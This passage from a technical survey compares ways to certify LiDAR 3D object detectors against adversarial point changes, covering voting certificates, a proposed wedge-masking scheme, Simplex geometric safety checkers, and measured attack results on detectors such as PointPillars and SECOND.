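With n = 2,048, k = 16 and r = 30, q is 21%, so a lead of 42 percentage points is enough. Here PointGuard certified 69.7% of test objects, while an attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary PointNet to zero. The rule also works for added and deleted points, with slightly different formulas, and PointGuard certified 53.5% of test objects against 150 deletions. Like median smoothing, the method relies on samples (10,000 per object), and its certificates hold with 99.99% confidence.

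Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, removed the randomness. They feed each point's coordinates into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same coordinates. This number assigns the point to one of 400 groups, and each group gets one vote. An added or deleted point affects one group, and a modified point affects at most two, the one it leaves and the one it enters. Apart from ties, if the winning label has M₁ votes and the runner-up M₂, the result is safe against

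(M₁ − M₂)/2 additions or deletions, or (M₁ − M₂)/4 modifications, rounded down.

For example, a vote of 300 to 60 tolerates 120 added points or 60 modified ones. On objects of 10,000 points, PointCert certified 79% against 50 arbitrary changes, including modifications. PointGuard certified none, because certification was impossible at the setting Zhang and colleagues chose. They used subsets of 256 points to match the two methods' accuracy on clean objects. Since 73% of such subsets contain at least one of 50 modified points, certification would require a lead of 146 percentage points, and the maximum is 100.

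Voting handles large changes to a few points but not small changes to all of them. If every point moves by a millimeter, the hash function reshuffles all the groups, and no group is certain to be unaffected. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) instead groups points by their role in the object's overall shape, computed from a graph of neighboring points, so that small movements should rarely change the groups. Every group still contains moved points, so the guarantee has to come from the stability of each group's result rather than from excluding the points the attacker changed.

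### Why thinning a full scan removes the car

Suppose a scan has 120,000 points, of which an attacker injected 200. A random subset of 400 points avoids all the injected ones with a probability of about

(1 − 200/120,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51.

A car with 300 points keeps only one of them on average, and in 37% of the subsets it keeps none. PointGuard's rule for added points would also require a lead of 95 percentage points, so the detector would have to find the car in nearly every subset.

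Larger subsets do not help. To keep 50 of the car's points, a subset must contain a sixth of the scan, and its chance of avoiding all 200 injected points is then about one in 10¹⁶. The total size of the scan makes no difference, because this chance depends only on the share of points kept.

Splitting the points into fixed groups fails for a similar reason. Tolerating 200 additions requires a lead of 400 votes, but a car with 300 points can appear in at most 300 groups. With ObjectSeeker's rule, one detection from a group with no added points would be enough, but guaranteeing such a group takes 201 groups, so each would contain an average of 1.5 of the car's points.

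Smaller attacks are only a little easier to handle. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR detectors, includes an attack that injects 300 points and another that places 20 close to the target. A random subset that has a 50% chance of excluding all 20 points contains 3.4% of the scan, or about ten points of the car.

A point cloud of a single object, such as a chair, can be thinned at random because a few points spread over the chair still show its outline. In a LiDAR scan, a car is already a small part of the input, and random selection removes about the same fraction of its points as of the attacker's. Masking a region removes every point there and leaves cars elsewhere with all their points.

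### A scheme with masks over viewing angles

A literature search found no certified masking scheme for LiDAR. The outline below is derived here and untested.

We assume that the attacker can add, delete and move any number of points, but only within a single wedge that starts at the sensor and is at most 10° wide horizontally. Whether this limit is realistic depends on what laser spoofing can achieve. A wedge suits LiDAR better than a square on the ground, because a false return near the sensor can replace a true one farther along the same beam, and the wedge contains both locations.

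The software would process each scan as follows:

1. Remove all points in a 15° wedge before voxelization and run the detector on the rest. Turn the wedge by 5° and repeat, 72 times in all.
2. Run the detector on the full scan.
3. Discard every masked box that comes within 2° of its wedge, since the detector may have seen only part of that object.
4. Delete a masked box if a box of the same class from the full scan overlaps it with an IoU above η. Apply NMS with the same threshold to the remaining masked boxes, and report them together with the boxes from the full scan.

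A 10° window always fits inside one of the wedges, because some wedge starts less than 5° before the window and is 5° wider than it. Removing the window leaves the attacked and clean scans with the same points in the same order. If the random seed is fixed, the caps on points and pillars also have the same effect on both scans.

To certify a car in a labeled scan, engineers would run the detector on the masked versions of that scan. A car seen from the side at 20 m spans about 11°, and six or seven of the 72 wedges come too close to it. If the detector still produces a good box when each of the other wedges is masked in turn, no attack in a window at least 7° from the car can make the detector miss it. At 62 scans per second, the test takes just over a second.

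ObjectSeeker's IoU bound applies unchanged to rotated boxes in three dimensions because it depends only on the sizes of overlaps. For a final IoU of 0.7, a threshold of η = 0.8 requires masked boxes with an IoU of 0.9, which is difficult for a LiDAR detector to achieve. With η = 0.95, an IoU of 0.75 is enough, but more near-duplicate boxes remain in the output.

Smaller steps between wedges allow certificates against closer attacks but require more runs. The last column assumes ten scans per second and the speed of PointPillars.

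| Step | Wedge | Masked scans | Closest attack covered, at 20 m | Graphics cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 12° | 180 | 4°, or 1.4 m | 30 |
| 5° | 15° | 72 | 7°, or 2.4 m | 12 |
| 10° | 20° | 36 | 12°, or 4.2 m | 6 |

Certified recall against distant windows could be close to ordinary recall, because removing points far to one side of a car should rarely affect its detection. ObjectSeeker's results for far patches on KITTI suggest the same, but they come from camera images and use a looser definition of success.

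### An attack from many directions

One false point every 10° defeats the scheme because no wedge contains all 36 points. Handling two separate windows would require removing wedges in pairs. Each original scan would then need 2,628 masked copies, which would take 42 seconds to process on one card.

It is better to reverse the mask and keep only one wedge at a time. Suppose the software keeps a 25° wedge and turns it in steps of 5°. A car that spans 11° then fits into one of the wedges with at least 2° to spare on each side. If the detector finds the car in that wedge, an attacker who controls every direction more than 12° from the car cannot affect the result. The certificate takes a single detector run.

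The drawback is that the detector sees only a narrow wedge of the scene and would probably need training on such wedges. Large or nearby objects would not fit, so the software would also need wider wedges. An attack with 20 points right next to the car defeats both versions of the scheme, as does an error that shifts every point slightly. Median smoothing is better suited to that kind of error.

### A car inside the mask

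If the attacked window contains the car, any mask that removes the attack also removes some or all of the car. A 15° wedge completely hides a side-on car more than about 15 m away. A car seen from behind is only 1.6 m wide, so the wedge hides it from about 6 m onward. The vehicle directly ahead, which is often the one that matters most, is therefore among the hardest to protect.

An alarm triggered by disagreement between detections in the full and masked scans would not catch an attacker who deletes all the car's points, because the detector would find nothing in any of the scans. A manufacturer could treat a direction with unexpectedly few returns as unknown instead of free, but that would be a separate check.

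### False boxes

The certificate covers only missed cars. An attacker who injects points in the shape of a car produces a box in the full scan and in every masked scan that keeps those points. A real car in the same place would appear in the same masked scans, so comparing them does not distinguish the fake car from a real one.

The scheme has to accept a box from any one scan to protect against missed cars, which creates 73 chances for an attack or an ordinary detector error to add a false box. ObjectSeeker limits ordinary errors by requiring higher confidence for masked boxes, at least 0.8 in the VOC tests. Requiring all masked scans to agree would remove the false boxes that the attack causes outside its own window, but the attacker could then remove a real car from the output by suppressing it in a single masked scan.

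False boxes are a practical concern for LiDAR. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for laser spoofing based on Waymo's recordings, found that detectors with better results on clean data partly recover from deleted points but are often more vulnerable to injected ones. A car that brakes for an object that does not exist can cause a collision behind it.

One possible remedy is a filter that checks whether the points in a box look like a real object. *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023) trains such a filter on the relation between distance and point density in small parts of each object. For most of the attacks tested, the filter removed at least 70% of forged cars, while the best earlier method removed less than 30%. These test results don't guarantee that the filter would work against new attacks.

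The certified scheme could still include such a filter if the software applied it to each masked scan before merging the boxes. On the clean copy, the filter would then process only untouched points, so its decision would be the same with or without the attack. If the filter ran on the full scan after merging, an attacker could try to make it reject a real car, and the certificate would no longer hold.

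## Leaving the detector uncertified and checking it with a simpler algorithm

Bounds, smoothing and masking are all ways to prove something about the neural detector or a modified version of it. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) propose leaving the detector uncertified and running a simple geometric algorithm alongside it. The algorithm checks only whether something solid is in the way, and its limits are simple enough to derive on paper.

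They start from four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. In three, the automated system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the checker does not need the object class. If O₁, …, O_M are the regions that the obstacles occupy, the car avoids all of them exactly when it stays out of their union, regardless of how the union divides into objects or what those objects are. The checker therefore needs only the distance to the nearest point of an obstacle and the stretch of road that the obstacle blocks. Bansal and colleagues accept that the class helps a car predict movement and plan maneuvers, but they do not count that as part of avoiding a collision.

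### A rule for separating obstacles from ground

Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss describe the simpler algorithm, Depth Clustering, in *Efficient Online Segmentation for Sparse 3D Laser Scans*. It arranges a scan as a range image, with one row for each laser, one column for each horizontal direction, and a measured distance in each entry. It doesn't use voxels, so no point can cross a voxel border.

In each column, the software starts with the lowest beam and works upward. It computes the angle of the line from each return to the next one up. On a flat road this angle is close to 0°, and on the back of a truck it is 90°. If the angle changes by more than 10° from one pair of returns to the next, the software marks the upper point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

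This rule has a jump too, at 10°, but a real obstacle usually lands far from it. At a horizontal distance D, a beam that points down by an angle ξ from a sensor at height H is at height H − D tan ξ. Let h₁ and h₂ be the heights at which the two lowest beams that clear the ground reach the obstacle's front face, and let g be the distance of the last return from the ground. For an upright obstacle of height h on flat ground, Bansal and colleagues prove that the rule detects it if

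h ≥ h₂,  or  h₁ ≤ h < h₂ and arctan(h₁/(D − g)) > 10°.

In the first case, two beams hit the obstacle. The angle goes from 0° on the road to some value α at the first hit and then to 90° at the second. The two changes add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more. In the second case, only one beam hits the obstacle, and the line from the road up to that hit must be steep enough by itself.

For example, if a sensor 2.18 m above the road has 64 beams spread evenly over 20°, its beams reach an obstacle 30 m away at heights 17 cm apart. If the last ground return is 0.5 m in front of the obstacle, the next beam hits the obstacle at a height of 13 cm. The line from the ground return to that hit rises at about 15°, so one hit is enough to detect the obstacle. If the last ground return is 1 m in front, the next beam hits at 9 cm and the line rises at only 5°. Detection then needs a second hit, which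 requires an obstacle at least 26 cm tall. In the worst position for the beams, a height of 29 cm is enough.

Measurement errors have little effect on the simpler algorithm. If every distance may be off by 5 cm, the line between two hits on the obstacle still rises at 58° or more, so one of the two changes in angle is at least about 29°. In PointPillars, by contrast, most points can end up in a different pillar if they move by 5 cm.

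### The other conditions

Bansal and colleagues extend the proof to sloping surfaces, obstacles that start above the ground, changes in the slope of the road and bounded range errors. For the sensor on Waymo's cars, the conditions are:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Height of the obstacle | 0.5 m is enough at any distance up to 75 m |
| Width of the obstacle | 7 cm at 30 m, 18 cm at 75 m |
| Slope of its surface | steeper than 10° |
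| Distance | at least 6.7 m, so that one beam hits the road first |
| Laser returns | every beam returns from the first solid surface it meets |

The height limit covers an upright surface, a surface at 60°, and one that starts 27 cm above the road, like the body of a sedan. Extra sensors mounted low on the car could cover the zone closer than 6.7 m.

The last condition fails in bad weather. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, estimate that haze cuts the range of a LiDAR by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A range of 75 m would shrink to 7.5 m in haze and 75 cm in dense fog. Because 75 cm is well inside the blind zone, no guarantee would remain in dense fog. Particles in the air can also reflect the beam before it reaches an obstacle.

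The proof also doesn't fully match the software. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss smooth the angles in each column before comparing them, to reduce the effect of sensor outliers. With a common five-point version of their filter, smoothing a single 18° angle between zeros reduces the largest change between adjacent angles to 7.7°. An obstacle with one hit could therefore fall below the 10° threshold, though one with two hits would still exceed it. Their algorithm also spreads the "ground" label between columns, whereas the proof treats each column separately. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers neither the noise filtering nor the grouping of points into objects, although their safety software uses both. The deterministic guarantee depends on closing this gap, which looks far easier than bounding a convolutional backbone.

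### What happens when the two disagree

*Perception Simplex* turns the algorithm into a safety layer. The name comes from the Simplex architecture in control engineering, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, proven one. Whenever either list of obstacles changes, the safety layer goes through the obstacles that Depth Clustering found:

1. It checks whether the neural detector's boxes cover the obstacle. In the road-data test, a match could overestimate the distance by at most 10 cm plus 5% and had to cover at least 75% of the obstacle's width as seen from the sensor.
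2. If nothing matches, it works out where the obstacle could be by the time the car has stopped, given its position, speed and greatest possible acceleration.
3. If that region overlaps the car's planned path, the car brakes. Otherwise the neural system stays in control.

The simpler algorithm has to read the raw laser data. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) studies controllers that receive only the positions and speeds of detected objects, so they cannot react to a car the detector misses.

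Another option is to train a second network to recognize when the detector is failing. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) did this for CenterPoint, using statistics of its internal values over several scans. In 15% of their test scans, CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. When set to flag 95% of those scans, the monitor also flagged 76% of the scans without a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues do not recommend the monitor as a safety mechanism on its own.

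### From detection range to a speed limit

A guaranteed detection range leads directly to a safe speed. If the car can brake at a rate a, reacts within a time L and has a distance D in which to stop, it can avoid a stationary obstacle at any speed up to

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues assume a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 s and obstacles at least 0.75 m high. The simulated sensor has 32 beams, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m and a speed limit of 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. With the Waymo sensor's 75 m, the same formula gives a limit of about 117 km/h, even with a longer reaction time of 0.15 s.

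The reaction time of 0.01 s is too short. In the paper's own measurements, obstacle detection took up to 38 ms and the comparison and braking logic up to 10 ms, not counting the wait for data. If the sensor delivers ten scans per second, that wait can add another 100 ms. The limit for the simulated car then falls modestly, to about 16.7 m/s.

### Road data and simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather recordings from Waymo. These contain 98,224 labeled obstacles, counted separately in every scan. Of those, 93,030 were outside the blind zone and 7,565 posed a risk of collision. The software matched 7,402 of the 7,565 automatically. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss, because in 153 cases the label was larger than the object or misplaced, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle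 into two boxes.

Zero misses is a good result, but it depends on the team's own judgment in 2% of the cases. Consecutive scans also show the same vehicles, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 7,565. The test did not measure the rate of false alarms.

For the simulations, Bansal and colleagues connected the safety layer to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. A car approached a stationary vehicle from 10 to 100 m away at 5 to 40 m/s, with ten runs for each combination and 2,400 runs in all. In a third of the runs, they removed the obstacle from the neural detector's output. Below the speed limit, these runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the start. Those outcomes could still include collisions, since a car at 15 m/s cannot stop within 10 m. Above the limit, the car with the safety layer crashed more often than the one that braked immediately.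 The starting speeds were 5 m/s apart, so the test could not distinguish a limit of 17.7 m/s from one of 16.7 m/s.

The checker also takes little computation. Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss process more than 70 scans per second from a 64-beam sensor on one core of a mobile processor.

### Needless braking and the 2026 follow-up

The safety layer brakes for anything that meets the geometric conditions. It cannot distinguish a child from a cardboard box, and without lane information it may stop for a car parked beside the road. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Synergistic Simplex*. They placed an obstacle in the next lane, hid it from the neural system and ran each design ten times in the CARLA simulator. The neural system alone finished the route every time, but with the 2022 safety layer it finished once.

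The remedy is to let the two layers exchange information. The safety layer takes lane boundaries from the neural system, brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, and only releases the accelerator for those in a neighboring lane. With this change, the car finished seven of the ten routes and still avoided every collision when the obstacle was in its own lane. The safety layer can also send the missed obstacle to the planner and request a new route before it brakes. In a separate simulator, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs.

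The proven layer relies on a neural network to detect lanes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles still holds if the lane detector is correct and neither detector depends on the other. They argue that a car with wrong lane boundaries is in danger anyway. But in their test both outputs come from a single network, TransFuser++, so an error in shared layers could hide an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time. The guarantee does not cover that case, and their analysis shows that the new design is then no safer than the old one and may be less safe.

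*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the same approach to air taxis, using a classical LiDAR check. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues also use it in a small rover whose neural controller and safety monitor share a chip but run in isolated environments. Without such isolation, a fault in the neural software could stop even a proven algorithm from running.

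It may be easier to tolerate false alarms than to remove them. In *GSeg3D*, Lodhi and Hertzberg (2026) note that existing methods for separating ground from obstacles often lack the precision that safety-critical systems need. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), which reports on work with off-road vehicles, adds a dust filter and points out that some ground is itself unsafe to drive on, which a check for obstacles would not reveal.

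### Is a certificate for the detector still necessary?

For one kind of failure, the checker guarantees more than any certificate described so far. The height and width limits apply to every scan that meets the conditions, while most of those certificates apply to only one recorded scan or simulated scene. The limits also stay valid when engineers retrain the detector.

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away, below the speed limit, and it assumes that the laser returns are genuine. An attacker can hide a car from both the detector and the checker by deleting returns, or make the vehicle brake by injecting them. The checker will still find an object shaped to confuse a neural network if the object is tall and wide enough and reflects the laser normally.

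The checker also proves a different property from the one defined at the start, which requires a box of the right class with enough overlap. Cheng's non-max-inclusion similarly gives up exact boxes, but it still requires a proof that the network finds the car. The safety layer cannot correct the neural detector's wrong headings or remove its false boxes.

Bansal and colleagues say that their design protects only against specific faults, and that each further kind of fault needs its own verifiable algorithm. They give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. If the neural detector misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the detector reports the deer, the safety layer stops intervening, even if the car then hits the animal, because swerving might cause a worse crash and the safety layer cannot evaluate that risk.

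They also call neural networks inherently unverifiable, which is too strong. The 2026 paper claims only that verification does not scale to the networks in modern vehicles, but it cites two verification methods from 2017, and verifiers have since proved properties of the image classifier VGGNet-16. The claim still holds for complete LiDAR detectors. If that changes, a certified detector would make the checker more practical, because fewer missed obstacles would mean fewer emergency stops.

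## Which changes to the point cloud a certificate would have to cover

A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set, so it is of little use if the changes that make detectors miss cars lie outside that set. Researchers have measured many such changes by attacking LiDAR detectors on recorded and simulated scans. Their attacks move, remove or add points.

### Moving every point by a few centimeters

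*LiDAR-SHIELD* tested SECOND and PointPillars on KITTI and on 3,000 scans from the CARLA simulator. The attacker had full access to the network and searched for the most harmful change of a given size. The table gives the share of its normal mean average precision (mAP) that each detector kept. mAP falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that do not exist.

| Change | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
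|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point may move 5 cm | 90.9% | 33.0% | 89.1% | 22.8% |
| Every point may move 10 cm | 65.5% | 10.6% | 73.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.5% of points removed | 83.2% | 80.3% | 95.3% | 90.0% |
| 1.5% of points removed | 68.0% | 57.4% | 85.3% | 80.0% |
| 300 points added | 65.3% | 75.8% | 78.5% | 93.9% |

The last row is for added points that may move up to 0.5 m from their starting positions. Raising this limit to 0.7 m made the attack on KITTI slightly weaker.

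Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) had already reported the PointPillars result in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, where the detector kept 32.9% of its mAP on KITTI at 5 cm and 7.3% at 10 cm. They traced most of the weakness to the offsets that PointPillars feeds into its network along with each point's coordinates. A version that used only the coordinates and the reflection strength kept 64.3% at 10 cm. Adding the offset from the pillar's mean reduced this to 25.2%, and adding the offset from the pillar's center instead reduced it to 11.6%. Varying the pillar width from 8 to 20 cm made no consistent difference.

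This is good for verification, because the mean offset is also one of the main obstacles to bounding a pillar. The center offset is easier to bound but did more damage in these tests, possibly because it lets the network react strongly to where a point lies in its pillar.

### Why attacks on voxel detectors look weak

Zhang and colleagues attacked eight detectors, including two that work directly on the points. At 10 cm, those two kept 14% and 19% of their mAP under the main attack, while the four voxel detectors kept 62% to 80%.

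Much of that difference comes from the attack. The attacker follows the gradient, which describes how the output responds to very small movements. The version of SECOND in these tests uses voxels of 5 × 5 × 10 cm and represents each by the mean of its points. All points in a voxel therefore have the same gradient, which doesn't reflect what happens when one of them crosses a border. Once the points have moved several centimeters, they fall into new voxels, and the planned change no longer has its intended effect. At 7 cm, the attack left SECOND with 103% of its normal mAP. Moving the points in the opposite direction reduced it to 86%.

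However, harmful changes exist. Zhang and colleagues also computed changes on other networks and applied them to the voxel detectors. The last column below gives the lowest result from any of their attacks with movements of up to 10 cm.

| Detector | Input to the network | mAP kept, main attack | mAP kept, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 70.8% | 41.9% |
| Voxel-RCNN | voxels | 80.2% | 47.8% |
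| Part-A² | voxels | 75.1% | 44.1% |
| PDV | voxels | 61.6% | 48.9% |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 49.8% | 37.7% |
| 3DSSD | points | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| PointRCNN | points | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Voxel detectors still do better, but by much less. SECOND's results in *LiDAR-SHIELD* may be too favorable for the same reason, since the paper's moved-point attacks on SECOND used only SECOND's own gradient.

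The grid therefore helps in practice by making harmful changes hard to find, but it doesn't help a verifier, which needs bounds that hold for every direction at once and on both sides of every voxel border a point can reach. With voxels this small, 71% of evenly spread points could change voxel if each moved by up to 1 cm, and all of them could at 2.5 cm.

Another of their results shows that a detector's score under attack isn't necessarily its worst case. After adversarial training, SECOND had a mAP of 85.0% on attacked scans and 65.6% on clean ones, so an attacker would have achieved a lower mAP by leaving the scans unchanged.

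### The opposite ranking in July 2026

Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two voxel detectors with two pillar detectors and found the pillar detectors more robust to moved points. For cars in nuScenes, average precision fell by 66% for the voxel detector CenterPoint and 39% for the newer voxel detector FocalFormer3D. It fell by 20% for PillarNeSt, a recent pillar design, and 10% for PointPillars. On Waymo, the voxel detectors lost 91% and 89%, and the pillar detectors lost 19% and 9%.

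The ranking for added points is also reversed. With added points, PointPillars lost 85% of its precision for cars in nuScenes and CenterPoint lost only 4%, whereas in *LiDAR-SHIELD* PointPillars withstood them better than SECOND.

The two studies used different attacks, datasets and voxel detectors, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Chandorkar and colleagues used an attack that lowers a combination of the class probability and the predicted overlap, and they expected it to work especially well on voxel detectors. Together, the two studies still rule out a general claim that either kind of cell is safer.

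Their attacks mostly made detectors miss objects, which supports starting with proofs that objects cannot be made to disappear. Attacks that moved points worked about as well on nearby objects as on distant ones. They also suspect that in FocalFormer3D, whose attention mechanism combines information from the whole scene, changes far from a car can affect whether it is detected. If so, a verifier could not examine only the area around the car.

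*Hi-ALPS* (2025), which tested six LiDAR detectors, notes that when an attack succeeds, it is unclear whether the detector is weak or the attack is strong. Results for LiDAttack, which adds a few points near an object without access to the network's internals, illustrate this problem. *LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported success rates of up to 90%. In *LiDAR-SHIELD*, a version with 20 added points lowered SECOND's mAP by about 25%, while Chandorkar and colleagues measured losses typically below 2.6%. Success rate and loss of precision are different measures, but that alone hardly explains such a wide spread. A certificate avoids the problem because it holds for every attack within its perturbation set.

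### Removing points, and what no certificate can cover

Removal attacks can be much more damaging when they concentrate on one object. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Hau, Co and colleagues (2021) moved between 10 and 200 randomly chosen points out of each target's box. On KITTI's moderate-difficulty cars, PointRCNN's average precision fell from 78.6% to 65.1% with 10 points moved and to 31.1% with 200. For cyclists, it fell from 56.3% to 9.4% with 200 points moved. Nearby objects were less affected because they contain more points.

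Current methods for verifying networks against attackers who change only a few cells cannot handle even the 10-point version. Ten moved points can change 20 voxels, whereas Deng and colleagues verified far smaller networks on images with at most six changed pixels.

The removal attacks in *ATLAS* (June 2026) are larger still, deleting 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide. The deletion rates come from measurements on real hardware. At 20°, where the rate is 100%, eight of the nine detectors missed the target in at least 99% of attacks, and the ninth missed it in 94%.

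No certificate for a LiDAR detector can cover an attack that removes every point on an object. Without its points, a car may leave a scan identical to one of an empty road, so a detector that had to report the car would also have to report one on the empty road. A perturbation set must therefore stop well short of removing the whole object.

The removal budgets in *LiDAR-SHIELD* are large enough to delete every point on many cars. In a scan of 120,000 points, a 0.5% budget allows 600 deletions, twice the number of points on a car with 300 returns. Detectors kept most of their mAP because the attack spread its deletions over the scene, but a proof for that car would have to allow for the loss of all 300 points. It would make more sense to set the budget per car, for example at 10% of its points.

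Added points can also create false boxes. In *ATLAS*, phantom cars of 100 to 1,000 points produced a matching box in 7% to 54% of cases, depending on the detector and the setting. A certificate against false boxes would need its own limit on the number of added points, because enough of them can look exactly like a real car.

### The approaches side by side

The last column compares each approach with the attacks above.

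| Approach | Changes covered | Guarantee | Detector | Largest result shown | Distance from measured attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding every stage, free points | Each point moves independently | Deterministic | Original design, special training | 94.9% of single objects with 2,048 points, ε = 0.01 (Lorenz and colleagues) | A few centimeters on a car, but no result for a detector |
| Bounding every stage, one parameter | Brightness, contrast or blur | Deterministic | Image detector with average pooling | 50 of 50 images with a small YOLOv3 (Brückner and colleagues) | No LiDAR result |
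| Certifying the core | Each feature changes by up to ξ | Deterministic | Retrained header, merged boxes | ξ = 0.001, from code with an error (Cheng) | No known conversion to centimeters |
| Sampling the outputs | Random changes | Probabilistic | Original | 85–97% of image objects that passed random tests (Liu and colleagues) | Excludes deliberate attacks |
| Median smoothing | One car turns or shifts | Probabilistic | Smoothed and retrained | SECOND, turns up to 20° (*COMMIT*) | About 23 times too small for 5 cm on every point |
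| Masking | Any change in one region | Deterministic | Combines many masked runs | IoU of 0.5 for 48.3% of VOC objects, far patches (Xiang and colleagues) | Excludes attacks on the car itself |
| Voting over groups of points | A limited number of changed points | Deterministic | Voting classifier | 79% of single objects, 50 of 10,000 points changed (*PointCert*) | Thinning a full scan removes the car |
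| Simple checker | Range errors on stationary obstacles | Deterministic | Original, plus a checker | Obstacles 0.5 m high, up to 75 m away (Bansal and colleagues) | Allows range errors of 5 cm, but not missing returns |

Smoothing falls short by a factor of 23 if all 100,000 points move. When each point moves 5 cm, the Euclidean distance over all points is 15.8 m, but 1,000 noisy copies with a noise level of 25 cm can certify at most 0.69 m. If only the 300 points on the car move, 0.69 m allows each of them to move 4 cm, which is close to the smallest attack in *LiDAR-SHIELD*.

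For small movements of single objects, splitting the points into groups may work better than smoothing. Zhou and colleagues, who group points by their role in the object's overall shape, report higher robustness than randomized smoothing at every size they tested. But they used 32 groups of 128 points per object, and most cars in a scan have far fewer points.

### Small movements, moving cars or missing points

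Researchers have not settled which of these changes a certificate should cover first. For camera images, *VerifIoU* similarly leaves open at which distance, and with which IoU threshold, a detection should be stable.

The best argument for covering independent point movements is their breadth. They include the range errors that sensors make in every scan, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and, if ε is large enough, small turns of the whole car. They also caused the largest losses in *LiDAR-SHIELD*. But the attacks that caused those losses adjusted every point to suit a particular network, while ordinary sensor error is not tailored to any network.

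Whole-object movements happen on every drive and take only a few numbers to describe, which makes them the most promising target for a deterministic proof. They are also the only type of change for which a complete LiDAR detector already has a probabilistic result. However, a proof for rigid rotation does not cover a dirty sensor or a car half hidden behind a van.

A certificate should cover removed points because removing them can hide a car. Hau and colleagues argue that a hidden car is more dangerous than a phantom one, because the vehicle may hit it. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) separates attacks that change a few points from those that affect a whole frustum, a slice of the sensor's view, and describes frustum attacks as more powerful. They are also the most likely to remove too many points for any certificate to help.

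Repeated scans of parked cars could show much of what a certificate would have to cover for ordinary errors. A stationary sensor would record the same street several thousand times, and engineers would look for cars that the detector finds in one scan and misses in another. They could match the points by laser and direction, then measure how far each point moved and how many disappeared. If most misses involve movements of a centimeter or two and no lost points, the certificate should cover independent movements of the points. If most involve lost points, a proof about movements would not cover the main cause. Deliberate attacks need a separate test on real hardware, which *ATLAS* leaves to future work.

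### Every case or nearly every case

The objection to probabilistic certificates applies mainly to output sampling, where a certificate can hold even if a small share of random changes make the detector miss the object. A smoothing certificate covers every change within its range, and taking more samples can reduce the chance that it is invalid to almost zero.

An attacker can search for that small share. Even without an attacker, a 2% failure rate is high for a sensor that produces ten scans per second. If real errors followed the tested distribution and a car stayed in view for an hour, the detector could miss it in 720 of 36,000 scans.

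The best argument for accepting probabilistic certificates is that they already work on full-size detectors. Lébé and colleagues write that formal verification does not yet apply to large detection models and datasets. A manufacturer may also find a deterministic proof for a tiny network less useful than a statistical statement about the real detector, particularly since fog or a broken sensor can invalidate both.

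Computing must/may bounds for a small PointPillars would test whether deterministic proofs are feasible. The model would have a narrow backbone, no caps and no offsets from the mean or center. For a few hundred labeled cars, each point on the car could move by up to 1 cm. Engineers would compute the must/may limits for the affected pillars, pass them to α,β-CROWN and check the resulting boxes with the safe-set condition. They would then attack the same cars, partly with changes computed on other networks, and also run the detector on 37,000 random changes per car.

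This gives the share of cars with a proof, the share that survives the attacks and the share that passes the random test. If the first two are close, deterministic proofs work at this scale and the next step is a larger model. If the verifier proves almost nothing even at 1 mm while the attacks also fail, the bounds are too loose. If the attacks hide many cars that passed the random test, a guarantee about random changes is the wrong one for security.

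### The detector in the car or a modified one

A manufacturer has usually spent years tuning and testing one detector, and would have to repeat those tests after replacing it with a smoothed, retrained or masked version. This is the strongest reason to insist on the original detector, which output sampling and the simple checker both leave unchanged.

Successful attacks limit what can be certified, because no method can prove that a detector will find a car after a change that is known to hide it. Under 10 cm attacks, PointPillars keeps about a tenth of its mAP on KITTI. That leaves very little to certify, so a useful certificate at that size would require changing the detector.

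Adversarial training can protect a detector against some changes with little loss of accuracy on clean scans. Zhang and colleagues used it to raise PointPillars' mAP under 10 cm attacks from 4.9% to 47.2%, while its mAP on clean scans fell only from 67.2% to 64.7%. This improvement is not a certificate, and adversarial training alone did little for the classifiers that Lorenz and colleagues tried to verify.

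Simple preprocessing in front of an unchanged detector looks less promising. Under attack at 10 cm, rotating each scan by 22.5° before detection raised PointPillars from 7.3% to 59.5% of its normal mAP, but this fell back to 7.7% once the attacker accounted for the rotation. Adding random noise once, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, also did not help against an attacker who knew about it.

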